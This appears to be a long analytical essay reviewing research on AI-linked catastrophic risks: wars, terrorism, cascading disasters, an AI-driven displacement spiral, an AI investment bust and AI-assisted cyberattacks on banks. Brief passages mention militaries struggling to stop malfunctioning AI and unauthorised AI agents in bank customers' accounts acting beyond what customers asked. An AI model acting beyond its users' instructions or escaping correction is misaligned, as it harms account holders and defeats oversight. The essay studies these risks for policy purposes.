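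Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into this formula, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose 20 suitable wars begin in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in half of them, a fifth of those come close to direct conflict, and diplomacy succeeds 95% of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is then 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 per decade. If diplomacy succeeds only 90% of the time, the figure doubles to 0.2, the same increase as if twice as many suitable wars had begun.

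Kempkey and colleagues address the objection that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the superpowers. They think the danger was real but that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. From 1977 to 1984, US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. Leaders had hours to decide, reliable ways to talk to each other, and some distance from the forces they sponsored. AI could reduce that time and distance, though it could also improve early warning.

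The Cold War record is compatible with their view but is weak evidence for it. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 2% chance of escalating, there would be a 36% chance that none escalated. The record would also be unsurprising if the chance of escalation were close to zero.

A second formula covers the indirect effects of many small wars:

P(great-power war) = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

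An instability effect above 1 means that smaller wars make great-power relations more dangerous, and an effect of 1 means that they make no difference. The effect might be above 1 partly because armies use these wars to test AI weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone footage, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that small wars speed up the spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders, which could discourage attacks.

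### The terrorism formula and the three verdicts

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Severity is the average harm done by an attack that succeeds. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by severity, so a 20% rise in all three raises it by 73%. One term can also rise while another falls. If AI encourages amateurs to try, there will be more attempts, but a smaller share of them may succeed.

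The paper considers three ways in which wars and AI could change these terms:

- Fighters learn skills in a war zone and take them elsewhere. This is highly likely to raise the success rate as AI advances, but unlikely to raise the number of attempts, because it makes people more capable and not more motivated.
- AI helps people plan attacks. This is likely to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. Severity is a weaker "realistic possibility", since attackers still have to obtain materials and avoid detection.
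- AI helps separate groups coordinate. All three terms could rise, but Kempkey and colleagues have low confidence here because they know of no case in which AI made a new kind of cooperation possible.

The evidence for the first of these is mostly about ordinary drones. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. According to later reports, people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but this cannot explain the earlier growth. So far, human skill rather than AI has spread from war zones.

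On the first two hypotheses, Kempkey and colleagues conclude that there is little support for treating smaller wars as a minor source of catastrophic risk. They leave the third, about loss of control, for further research, but argue that armies under pressure may deploy unreliable AI, give it too much authority, and struggle to notice or stop it when it goes wrong. They think this is most plausible in fragile states where AI takes over officials' work, so this part of the paper is the closest to the idea of a collapsing government.

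A verdict of "highly likely" means high confidence that a term would increase, but the increase could still be tiny. All of the verdicts also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get capable AI. The paper never estimates the risk of great-power war, so it cannot show that the risk of smaller wars is within a factor of ten of that risk.

### Five shared variables and the missing interactions

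Kempkey and colleagues identify five variables that appear in more than one of their pathways, and suggest that these are the best places to intervene:

- The quality of information, because leaders find it harder to defuse a crisis when they cannot tell real evidence from fabricated evidence.
- The time available for decisions, which shrinks when automated systems react faster than people can.
- How threatened the great powers feel, which affects both whether they join a particular war and how tense their relations are in general.
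- The spread of AI capabilities to armed groups and rival states.
- The erosion of norms, such as those against arming terrorists or violating borders.

The paper does not model how the pathways affect one another, and it notes that this could bias the result either way. If terrorism and proxy wars make each other worse, treating them separately understates the total. If both grow because AI is spreading, counting that spread in each pathway overstates the total. The paper does not resolve how to separate compounding from a common cause.

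Every pathway in the paper begins with a war, so it doesn't cover an economic collapse that comes first, but its formulas still help in thinking about one. A depression might start more civil wars and leave foreign ministries short of staff, which would raise the risk. But it might also leave great powers unable to pay for proxy forces. In the invented example above, if a depression increased the number of wars from 20 to 30 but halved the involvement rate, the expected number of great-power wars would fall from 0.1 to 0.075 per decade. Whether a depression raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on which term changes most.

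### Maps and lists of catastrophes

Two older works cover a wider range of risks but leave out the link between an economic collapse and war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI could raise existential risk without becoming generally intelligent. Its main product is a cause-and-effect diagram, with AI's effects on relations between states, companies and citizens, on cybersecurity and on public information on one side, and nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, natural disasters and future AI that people cannot control on the other.

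In the route most relevant to war, AI rivalry could raise tension between great powers, which could lead to the use or development of nuclear and biological weapons. In other routes, polarisation could make it harder for governments to act, or arms races could divert money and attention from other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare this diversion to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. None of the seven kinds of link in the diagram involves job losses or a financial crash.

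By design, the paper covers little about how AI could reduce these risks, so the diagram cannot show whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance. Its arrows show only that one thing could plausibly affect another, not how strongly.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen catastrophes into a grid. The rows show how powerful the AI is, from narrow systems to a superintelligence that controls the world. The columns show who or what is responsible, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist, the AI itself, or many competing parties. Identifying who or what is responsible shows whether prevention should focus on scientists, governments or the AI.

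Turchin and Denkenberger's grid includes swarms of killer drones and wars between rival AI systems. They thought drone swarms were more likely to make the world unstable than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. They also described a computer virus that shuts down power, transport and food production. As factories and farms lose the ability to run without computers, an attack on computers could leave people without food, heating and medicine. They thought such attacks might threaten human extinction only if they hit many kinds of system at once.

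The paper treats unemployment inconsistently. The introduction excludes it as outside the paper's scope, yet the grid includes "AI-driven unemployment". In the scenario the paper describes, people without work lose their sense of worth and turn to addictive AI-made drugs or entertainment, and the population slowly declines, but there are no riots or wars. The paper also leaves the probability of every scenario to future work, so the number of scenarios doesn't indicate how large the danger is.

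### Numbers for cascades up to 2075

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), from researchers at Stanford University, is the only one of these works that projects figures over time. It begins with five stories about the next 50 years: a technology boom that ends in collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms and a third world war. It then turns them into changes in 19 indicators, including world GDP and trade as a share of GDP.

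The researchers first extend past trends in each indicator to 2075. They then raise or lower the indicator's growth rate to fit the scenario, by 50% for a large effect, 30% for a medium one and up to 10% for a small one. They assume, based on the Great Depression, that the damage lasts about a decade and is worst in the first five to seven years. Finally, they combine the scenarios to see what happens when catastrophes occur close together.

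The main result is that the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but shows no visible recovery by 2075 if several catastrophes happen in quick succession around 2050.

Both parts of that result come largely from the inputs. In most of the single scenarios, a shock only slows growth, and recovery is modeled on a depression from which the United States recovered. In the combined scenarios, the researchers make growth negative and allow very little rebound before 2075. An economy that shrinks by 3% a year from 2050 will be less than half its original size by 2075, whatever the cause. The 25-year limit is also just the time from the middle of the modeled period to its end, so the model does not cover a recovery in 2080.

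Some of the figures are rough, including those in the war scenario. A nuclear winter cuts world output in 2070 to 80% below its 2025 level, and output barely regains the 2025 level by 2075. To achieve this, the survivors of a mass famine would have to increase output by about 38% a year for five years.

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* also gives three answers to its main question, which is how many catastrophes would put humanity on a path to extinction. The answer is three to five in the abstract, five to seven in the discussion if two catastrophes do twice the damage of one, and two or more in the conclusion. The answers differ partly because they depend on how strongly the catastrophes interact, which is assumed, not measured. The model does not include deaths, so a "path to extinction" here means a steep economic decline.

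The model does not include an AI-driven economic collapse. In its runaway AI scenario, AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, mostly to the benefit of elites, and GDP rises. In the scenario where all the disasters happen together, a shortage of metals makes the major powers more aggressive, China invades Taiwan in 2055, and a world war fought with AI weapons and cyberattacks cripples the main financial centres. Economic strain contributes to war in that scenario, but AI does not cause the strain.

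### What a better calculation would need

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, set out what a calculation of combined losses would have to include. They write the expected loss as:

R = E[g(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ; D)]

Each X is a disturbance, such as a fall in employment or an attack on a power grid. D represents how the affected systems depend on one another and how people respond. The function g calculates the total loss from the disturbances and D, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The same cyberattack causes a smaller loss in a country whose shops can still take cash than in one whose shops cannot, because the two countries have different values of D.

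Because g need not be a simple sum, the formula allows for disasters whose combined harm is greater than the sum of their separate harms. Sienicki and Sienicki do not put values into the formula or give any probabilities, and they say they have not established that a chain of smaller failures is more likely than one enormous disaster.

They also distinguish failures with a common cause from failures that spread from one system to another. Emergency credit could keep a bank's failure from shutting down a port, but it would not fix a faulty AI model that both the bank and the port use.

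### Which links have evidence

The six works cover different parts of the chain, and they rely on different kinds of evidence:

| Work | AI damages the economy | Economic damage leads to violence | AI makes violence more likely or worse | Violence damages the economy | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thought experiment, with sources for some steps |
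| Kempkey and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Formulas without numbers, historical cases, expert judgement |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | No | No | Yes | No | Review of research and a causal diagram |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Briefly | No | Yes | Yes | List of imagined scenarios |
| *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* | No | In one scenario | Yes | Yes | Projections from assumed growth rates |
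| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes | No | Yes | In general terms | Conceptual analysis |

The links in the second column are the weakest. Only Kasirzadeh connects AI job losses to war, and she does so in a story. None of the six works measures whether an economic collapse makes violence that uses AI more likely. Others concentrate on one part of the chain. For example, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke write about military AI and global catastrophe, while the Citrini scenario, a fictional account of an AI-driven slump, is about jobs and finance.

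Agreement among the six is also weak evidence, much weaker than agreement among six independent studies would be. All of them expect AI to make violence more dangerous, but they draw on many of the same earlier writers, and Kasirzadeh cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen directly.

### Can anyone test these scenarios?

A fair objection is that a chain of events this long is impossible to test before it happens. Kasirzadeh responds to a version of this objection, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction. She argues that the complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too, and that it should encourage governments to monitor warning signs. She leaves validating the hypothesis to future computer simulations.

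This reply is only partly convincing, because a realistic hypothesis can still be untestable. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage a society can take before it reaches the critical threshold. If a country survives a major cyberattack during a depression, a supporter can say that it had not reached the threshold yet. No event short of collapse can count against the hypothesis unless it includes a stated threshold, or at least a measurable sign that one is close.

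Simulations will not help much if, like the projections to 2075, they assume from the start that combined catastrophes would allow almost no recovery. A more useful simulation would first have to reproduce events its designers had not used to build it, such as the bank failures of the 1930s or the spread of a real blackout. The designers could then vary how strongly the catastrophes interact and report the point at which the conclusion changes.

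The individual links in these scenarios are easier to test than the whole chain. Sienicki and Sienicki note that economic shocks, cyberattacks and military errors happen without advanced AI, so researchers need to find out how much AI changes them. They could check whether regions that lost more jobs to automation take longer to recover from power cuts, or whether plotters who use AI succeed more often than those who don't. Evidence for one link does not prove the next, but if a link fails its test, researchers can rule out every scenario that depends on it.

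A scenario can also be useful when nobody knows how likely it is. Bank regulators, for example, run stress tests on imaginary recessions to find out which banks would fail. An emergency planner could use the 2040 storm in the same way, to check how long a city's hospitals could run without grid power if the government were also short of money. But a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preventing the storm would need some idea of its probability.

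## How AI could cause an economic collapse

Firms could replace so many workers with AI that households stop spending because they have lost their wages. Investors could lose the money they have put into AI and stop lending to everyone else. Attackers could use AI to shut down banks and payment systems. Economists have argued most about the first of these, because it could happen even if AI works as well as its developers hope.

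### Citrini's displacement spiral

In February 2026, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a slump. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening lines, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprinted.

The slump comes from a displacement spiral, a loop in which firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and firms respond by replacing more workers. The loop is possible because "one person's spending becomes another person's income", as Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) put it. The essay's story goes roughly like this:

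1. Firms begin laying off office workers in early 2026. Profits rise, and firms spend them on more AI. By October the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, is close to 8,000.
2. GDP grows quickly while household spending weakens. Commentators start to talk about "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches most people.
3. A US recession begins in the second quarter of 2027, according to Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*.
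4. Companies use AI to write their own software and stop paying for subscriptions. Software firms such as Zendesk then default on billions of dollars of private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.
5. The losses spread from private credit to life insurers and the mortgage market, in the summary by Longport's *From the "June 2028 Research Report"*. People who had excellent credit when they bought their homes have lost the salaries that were paying for them, and US home loans total $13 trillion.
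6. Western clients cancel contracts with the Indian IT companies TCS, Infosys and Wipro. India had been exporting over $200 billion of IT services a year. The rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 India is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund.
7. In June 2028 US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the steps by which AI could cause an economic collapse in the United States, and *Contract cancellations at TCS, Infosys, Wipro, ghost GDP and S&P 500* (Mudgill, 2026) describes the steps in India.

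Share prices fell when the essay came out. India's index of IT companies fell by as much as 5.3% in a day, its worst fall since August 2023, according to ThePrint's *Indian IT stock selloff deepens on AI scare after Citrini report*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The sell-off is evidence that investors were nervous, but it is little help in judging how likely the scenario is.

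In the scenario in *The 2028 global intelligence crisis*, the United States is in a severe recession by June 2028, which might or might not become a lasting fall in most people's incomes. US unemployment is still rising when the scenario ends, but it is well below the 25% of the Great Depression. The essay's closing passage, which james22 copied to an investors' forum, says that "repricing is not the same as collapse".

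The United States could tax the companies that profit from AI, but India would lose wages and export earnings while most of the profits went abroad. An 18% fall in the rupee would also raise the price of imports bought in dollars by about 22%. An AI-driven collapse could therefore start in a country that develops little of the AI.

### Why firms might not hold back

If firms can see that mass layoffs will cost them their customers, they have a reason to stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a mathematical model to find out whether they would. In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its workers to replace. Every replaced worker reduces spending on the firms' products by:

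ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the worker's wage, η is the share of lost income that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products. Suppose the wage is $100, AI does the same work for $30, workers recover 30% of their lost income, and they spend half of their income on these firms' products. Each replacement then saves the firm $70 and costs all the firms together $35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $100).

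With ten firms, the firm that automates a task bears only $3.50 of that $35. It keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs more than $66.50. If the ten firms acted together, they would stop at $35. In this model, they automate 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profits, and that ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would not over-automate, because it would bear the whole $35.

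This explains why foresight might not stop the layoffs. But the model does not produce a spiral, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Lost sales therefore never cause further automation in the model. The basic version assumes that wages are fixed and that the firms' owners spend nothing in the market. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions, the excess automation shrinks or starts later but does not go away.

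### When the loop dies out and when it grows

Whether the loop grows depends on how many further layoffs each round causes. In an invented example, firms replace 100 workers who earn $50,000 each, a total of $5 million. New jobs and benefits make up 40% of that, so the workers lose $3 million. They cut their spending by 80 cents for each dollar of lost income, so firms lose $2.4 million in sales. If firms cut wages by 60 cents for each dollar of lost sales, they save $1.44 million by laying off about 29 more people.

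The ratio between one round and the next is:

(1 − 0.4) × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.288

The 29 layoffs lead to about 8 more, and those to about 2, for a total of about 140 lost jobs, including the original 100. An ordinary recession spreads this way, and it dies out because each round of layoffs causes a smaller one.

The loop grows only if the ratio is above 1. That requires workers to recover very little of their lost income and firms to cut their wage bills by more than the sales they lose. Citrini's story depends on firms responding this way, with managers reacting to falling sales by replacing workers they would otherwise have kept.

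| | Loop dies out | Loop grows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lost wages replaced | 40% | 10% |
| Spending cut per dollar of lost income | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| Wages cut per dollar of lost sales | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| Ratio between rounds | 0.288 | 1.215 |
| Jobs lost in the first four rounds | 100, 29, 8, 2 | 100, 122, 148, 179 |

In the growing loop, the first ten rounds destroy about 2,800 jobs. If each round took three months, ten rounds would take two and a half years, close to the period Citrini's story covers. The loop would end when firms ran out of jobs that AI could do more cheaply, but it could do great damage before then.

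Small changes are enough to stop the collapse. If benefits replaced more than about 26% of lost wages and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall from 1.215 to below 1. At 40%, it would fall to 0.81.

The calculation so far also leaves out spending from the money that firms save. In the growing loop, firms cut $1.50 of wages for each dollar of sales they lose, which leaves them 50 cents to spend on AI or pay to shareholders. If the recipients spend half of that, the ratio falls to 1.215 − 0.25 = 0.965, and the loop slowly dies out. In the milder case, the first 100 layoffs would cause no second round if shareholders and AI companies spent at least $2.4 million of the $5 million saved.

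### The case that prices, new spending and policy would break the loop

The trading firm Citadel Securities answered Citrini within days. Its *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) points out that owners reinvest their profits, spend them or pay tax on them. However, owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. The reply also relies on the accounting rule that total output equals total spending, so output cannot keep rising while spending collapses.

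The rule is correct, but more of Citrini's story is consistent with it than the reply suggests. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, of which households buy $70 and firms and the government buy the rest. If households cut their spending to $60 and firms spend an extra $15 on data centres, output rises to $105 while ordinary people become poorer. The rule also holds in a depression, when output and spending fall together. It rules out permanent Ghost GDP, but not a boom in data centres followed by a slump.

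For a slump of this kind to happen, Imas writes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, most people would have to lack the money to buy what AI can produce, and the owners would have to have no desire to buy more. Firms would then cut production and investment, and output would shrink even though the economy could produce more than ever. Citadel points out in its reply that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week by the early 21st century. Keynes was wrong because people kept finding new things to want. This is good evidence that owners would also keep wanting more, though those people had rising wages to spend.

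Citadel also doubts that firms could replace workers so quickly, partly because most new technologies spread slowly at first and eventually level off, and partly because computing power is expensive. If firms all try to automate at once, they bid up the price of chips and electricity until some workers are cheaper than AI again. Citrini instead assumes that an AI programmer comes to cost little more than the electricity it uses. Both could be partly right, since a chip shortage can delay automation for a few years without stopping it.

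Large organisations are also slow to change. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, thought the companies in Citrini's essay respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". After the essay, the centre asked finance experts whether an AI boom would lower the share prices of firms with many office workers. With answers weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain. The poll was about share prices, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a depression.

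Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, offers an older example of delay in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, yet the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. In Rajan's view, the outcome depends heavily on competition between AI companies:

- If a few companies dominate, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Former office workers compete for jobs as waiters and gardeners, and wages fall there too.
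- If many companies sell similar AI, it will be cheap. The firms that use it can cut their own prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere, and people's savings buy more.

He thinks current trends favour competition. Lower prices would be less help to people with no income, and could hurt people with mortgages, because their debt would stay the same while wages and house prices fell.

Central banks can also respond by cutting interest rates. The economist Luca Fornaro models an AI slump that begins with workers losing income, and finds that lower rates can turn it into a boom. This response is limited because AI worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment, and because central banks have little room to cut rates further once they reach zero. The US Federal Reserve's main rate was far from zero in December 2026. Investors expected the Fed to raise it to about 4.1%,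 according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

According to Citadel, a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing power, all at once. The worked example suggests that these conditions are too strict. The loop can grow for a while even if AI replaces far less than all labour, provided that governments are slow to respond and owners save most of their gains. But several conditions must still hold at the same time, and the government can change at least one of them within months by paying benefits.

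A milder outcome has a historical precedent. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg reports that Allen sees a similar pause in the US and British economies since the early 1970s. Decades of stagnant wages are a serious problem but not an economic collapse, and demand did not collapse in either period.

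### A bust in AI investment

AI companies and their suppliers are spending heavily on data centres before they know how much customers will pay. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP, in early 2026. Goldman Sachs expected the largest technology companies to borrow about a third of the money they invested in AI that year (VandeHei, 2026, *Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world*). If that share applied to the whole $650 billion, borrowing would total roughly $215 billion.

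The companies also invest in each other and buy from each other. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, and its share price rises. If the developer then fails to find enough paying customers, the chip maker loses its investment and a major customer at the same time. A bank that had lent to both companies and treated them as separate risks would have underestimated the chance of both loans going bad together.

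Investors in AI could get poor returns even if the technology works well for its users. Under the strong competition that Rajan hopes for, AI is cheap and most of the benefit goes to the firms that use it, so the companies that built the data centres might not earn enough to repay their loans. If one company came to dominate instead, governments would probably limit its profits, and Rajan asks how it would then service its debts and whether a financial crisis would follow.

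The direct effect on output would be smaller than headlines about AI spending suggest. If AI investment worth 2% of GDP fell by half, the loss would be 1% of GDP, about half that of a typical recession, and less after subtracting imported chips. Some towns would suffer much more, since AI investment supports factory and construction jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that US manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 with help from AI spending, while total employment fell.

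Falling share prices could do more damage than cancelled data centres. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute judged that high share prices, which make households feel richer and spend more, were supporting demand more than AI investment itself. He thought the popular claim that only AI spending had kept the United States out of recession in 2025 was not yet true, but could become true because the spending was fragile and the rest of the economy was weak.

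### How the losses would reach banks and pensions

Pension funds own shares, so a fall in AI share prices directly reduces their assets. A fund with half of its money in shares, and 40% of that half in AI-related companies, would lose 10% of its assets (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) if AI shares lost half their value and nothing else changed. People with individual retirement accounts would bear the loss themselves. An employer or city that has promised a fixed pension would have to make up the difference, perhaps by cutting staff.

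Banks are more exposed to loans than to shares. They lend to companies that build data centres, and some also lend to private credit funds that lend to those companies. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $8 of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. If $5 of its assets are AI loans and half of that is never repaid, its capital falls to $5.50. The bank survives, but it has to lend less to everyone, including firms that have nothing to do with AI. If it has $15 of AI loans and half is never repaid, its capital falls to $0.50, and other banks may refuse to deal with it.

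We can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth from the amount that AI companies have borrowed, because the damage also depends on who bears the losses. A loss of $100 billion spread over thousands of pension funds would be painful but manageable, whereas the same loss at a few large banks might start a panic. If Goldman's estimate is right, the largest companies still pay for about two-thirds of their AI investment with their own money. Losing that money would make shareholders poorer but would not cause defaults.

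The dot-com crash of 2000 is an encouraging comparison because it did not cause a banking crisis. The internet eventually exceeded most predictions from the 1990s, but many of the most fashionable companies still failed. VandeHei thinks the present boom feels different because giant companies with strong finances are behind it, but adds that their growing use of borrowed money is part of the danger. The US housing bust, which led to a banking crisis, involved far more household debt than AI investment does.

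If AI is useful and cheap, it could replace software companies' products while earning data-centre companies too little to repay their debts. A lender to both could then lose money on both sets of loans, which it might have expected to offset each other.

### AI and attacks on banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic, an AI company, announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew that such models could help hackers, and that the banks were preparing their defences. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Regulators class all the invited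 banks as important to the stability of the whole financial system.

Anthropic found that its model Mythos could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. At first, it gave the model only to selected companies so that they could fix their systems. In one of Anthropic's published examples, the model broke into a browser in a way that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the published examples involved a bank's own systems.

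AI is well suited to hacking because it can learn from each step of an attack whether that step worked, according to economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, *A Mythos moment?*, July 2026). After each step, the computer returns an error message or some other sign of success or failure, which an AI model can use to choose its next move. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos solved 68.6% of expert-level hacking tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, solved 71.4%. Both also took over an entire simulated company network in some of their attempts.

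Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack of this kind would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with several other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest model. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, each success would cost an average of $5 million to $10 million with Mythos and $50,000 to $100,000 with the cheapest model. The cheapest model would probably succeed less often, which would narrow the gap in cost per success.

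Defenders can use the same tools. Firefox developers fixed six times as many security bugs per month after the Mythos announcement as before it. But a bank has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Banks also share software and suppliers, so a company that finds a flaw helps many others but receives only part of the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on finding flaws.

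People reported about 10 critical software flaws a day between 2022 and 2025, and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. AI finding more flaws could explain the increase, but so could the growth in software and in the number of people searching it. Somebody can usually fix a reported flaw, so the rise could reflect better defence as much as greater danger.

In October 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind millions of websites. Government sites around the world went offline, and the US National Security Agency told organisations to repair their systems immediately or disconnect them. In the same week, major banks found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, some trying to do things the customers had not asked for. VandeHei, who reported both events, wrote that banks and AI companies were planning for the "day after" a larger attack. People at leading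 AI companies told him the chance of such an attack in the coming months was well above 50%. They know the technology well, but they did not define a larger attack, so their estimate is hard to check.

### What would turn an outage into a collapse

When payments stop, shops cannot take cards and employers cannot pay wages. Even a profitable business may be unable to pay its suppliers if it cannot collect the money it is owed. Customers who cannot see their balances may try to withdraw everything as soon as the system returns, even from banks that were not attacked.

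A short outage would still be far from a collapse. If an attack stopped the entire economy for five of the year's roughly 250 working days, and nobody made up the lost work, output that year would be about 2% lower. The actual loss would be smaller, because many people would keep working during the outage and most would catch up on at least some of the work they missed.

An attack would cause lasting economic damage only if engineers could not repair the affected systems within a week. Attackers could alter account records so gradually that the backup copies were wrong too. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions in payment and trading systems can be hard to detect and undo. A central bank can lend money to a bank facing a run, but the loan would not restore reliable records of who owns what. Physical attacks on data centres could also stop payments, and the damage would take longer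 to repair.

The authorities have some advantages. Regulators already make banks hold capital against losses from cyberattacks, and selected banks and technology companies received Mythos before the public did. No cyberattack has yet caused a national financial crisis, but that record comes mostly from years when a skilled team had to plan each attack, so it is less reassuring about the future.

### Jobs and wages at the end of 2026

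US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, but the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. The government also lowered its earlier job figures for September and October by 78,000. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly bad".

Both could find support because the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work. Even if all of them had lost their jobs to AI and still wanted work, counting them would raise the unemployment rate only to about 4.6%.

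Wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. This fits Citrini's prediction of weak real wages but not its prediction of falling prices. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the hiring slowdown to inflation and high interest rates. Citrini's recession is not due to start until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to say the scenario was wrong, but the economy was not heading towards it.

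Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. They also report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half the cases. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so these cuts are too small to show up in the national figures. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

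In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, the company's AI model, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason is that every occupation on the Labor Department's list includes tasks Claude does not handle, so people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

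Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reports that McCrory's finding conflicts with the warnings of his chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory's data cannot refute this prediction, because the five years don't end until 2030, but they are evidence against the idea that mass replacement had already begun by mid-2026.

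The comparison could miss some effects. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous occupation, so they may not be counted among exposed workers. If displaced accountants take restaurant jobs and push out other workers, unemployment could rise in both groups without changing the gap between them. But with overall unemployment at 4%, neither effect could have been very large.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter in July 2026 saying that institutions "must act now". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of the four-sentence letter. The signatories say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They include large-scale job loss among the risks and higher living standards among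 the opportunities.

McCrory and the signatories can both be right, because he measured what AI had done by mid-2026 and they warned about what it might do by 2036. The letter doesn't give the probability of a collapse or describe how one would happen, but its signatories show that many leading economists take the possibility seriously. That was less clear when the main source was a work of financial fiction.

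### Speed, reach and total output

The three kinds of collapse would leave a government with different amounts of warning and money:

| | Displacement spiral | Investment bust | Cyber shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several years; about two in Citrini's scenario | Share prices fall within days, and defaults and layoffs follow over months | Hours or days |
| Who suffers first | Office workers, and countries that export office services | Shareholders, lenders, builders and chip makers | Customers of the banks and payment systems attacked |
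| Total output | Can rise at first, then falls if owners and governments spend too little | Falls | Falls sharply, and recovers quickly if the records survive |
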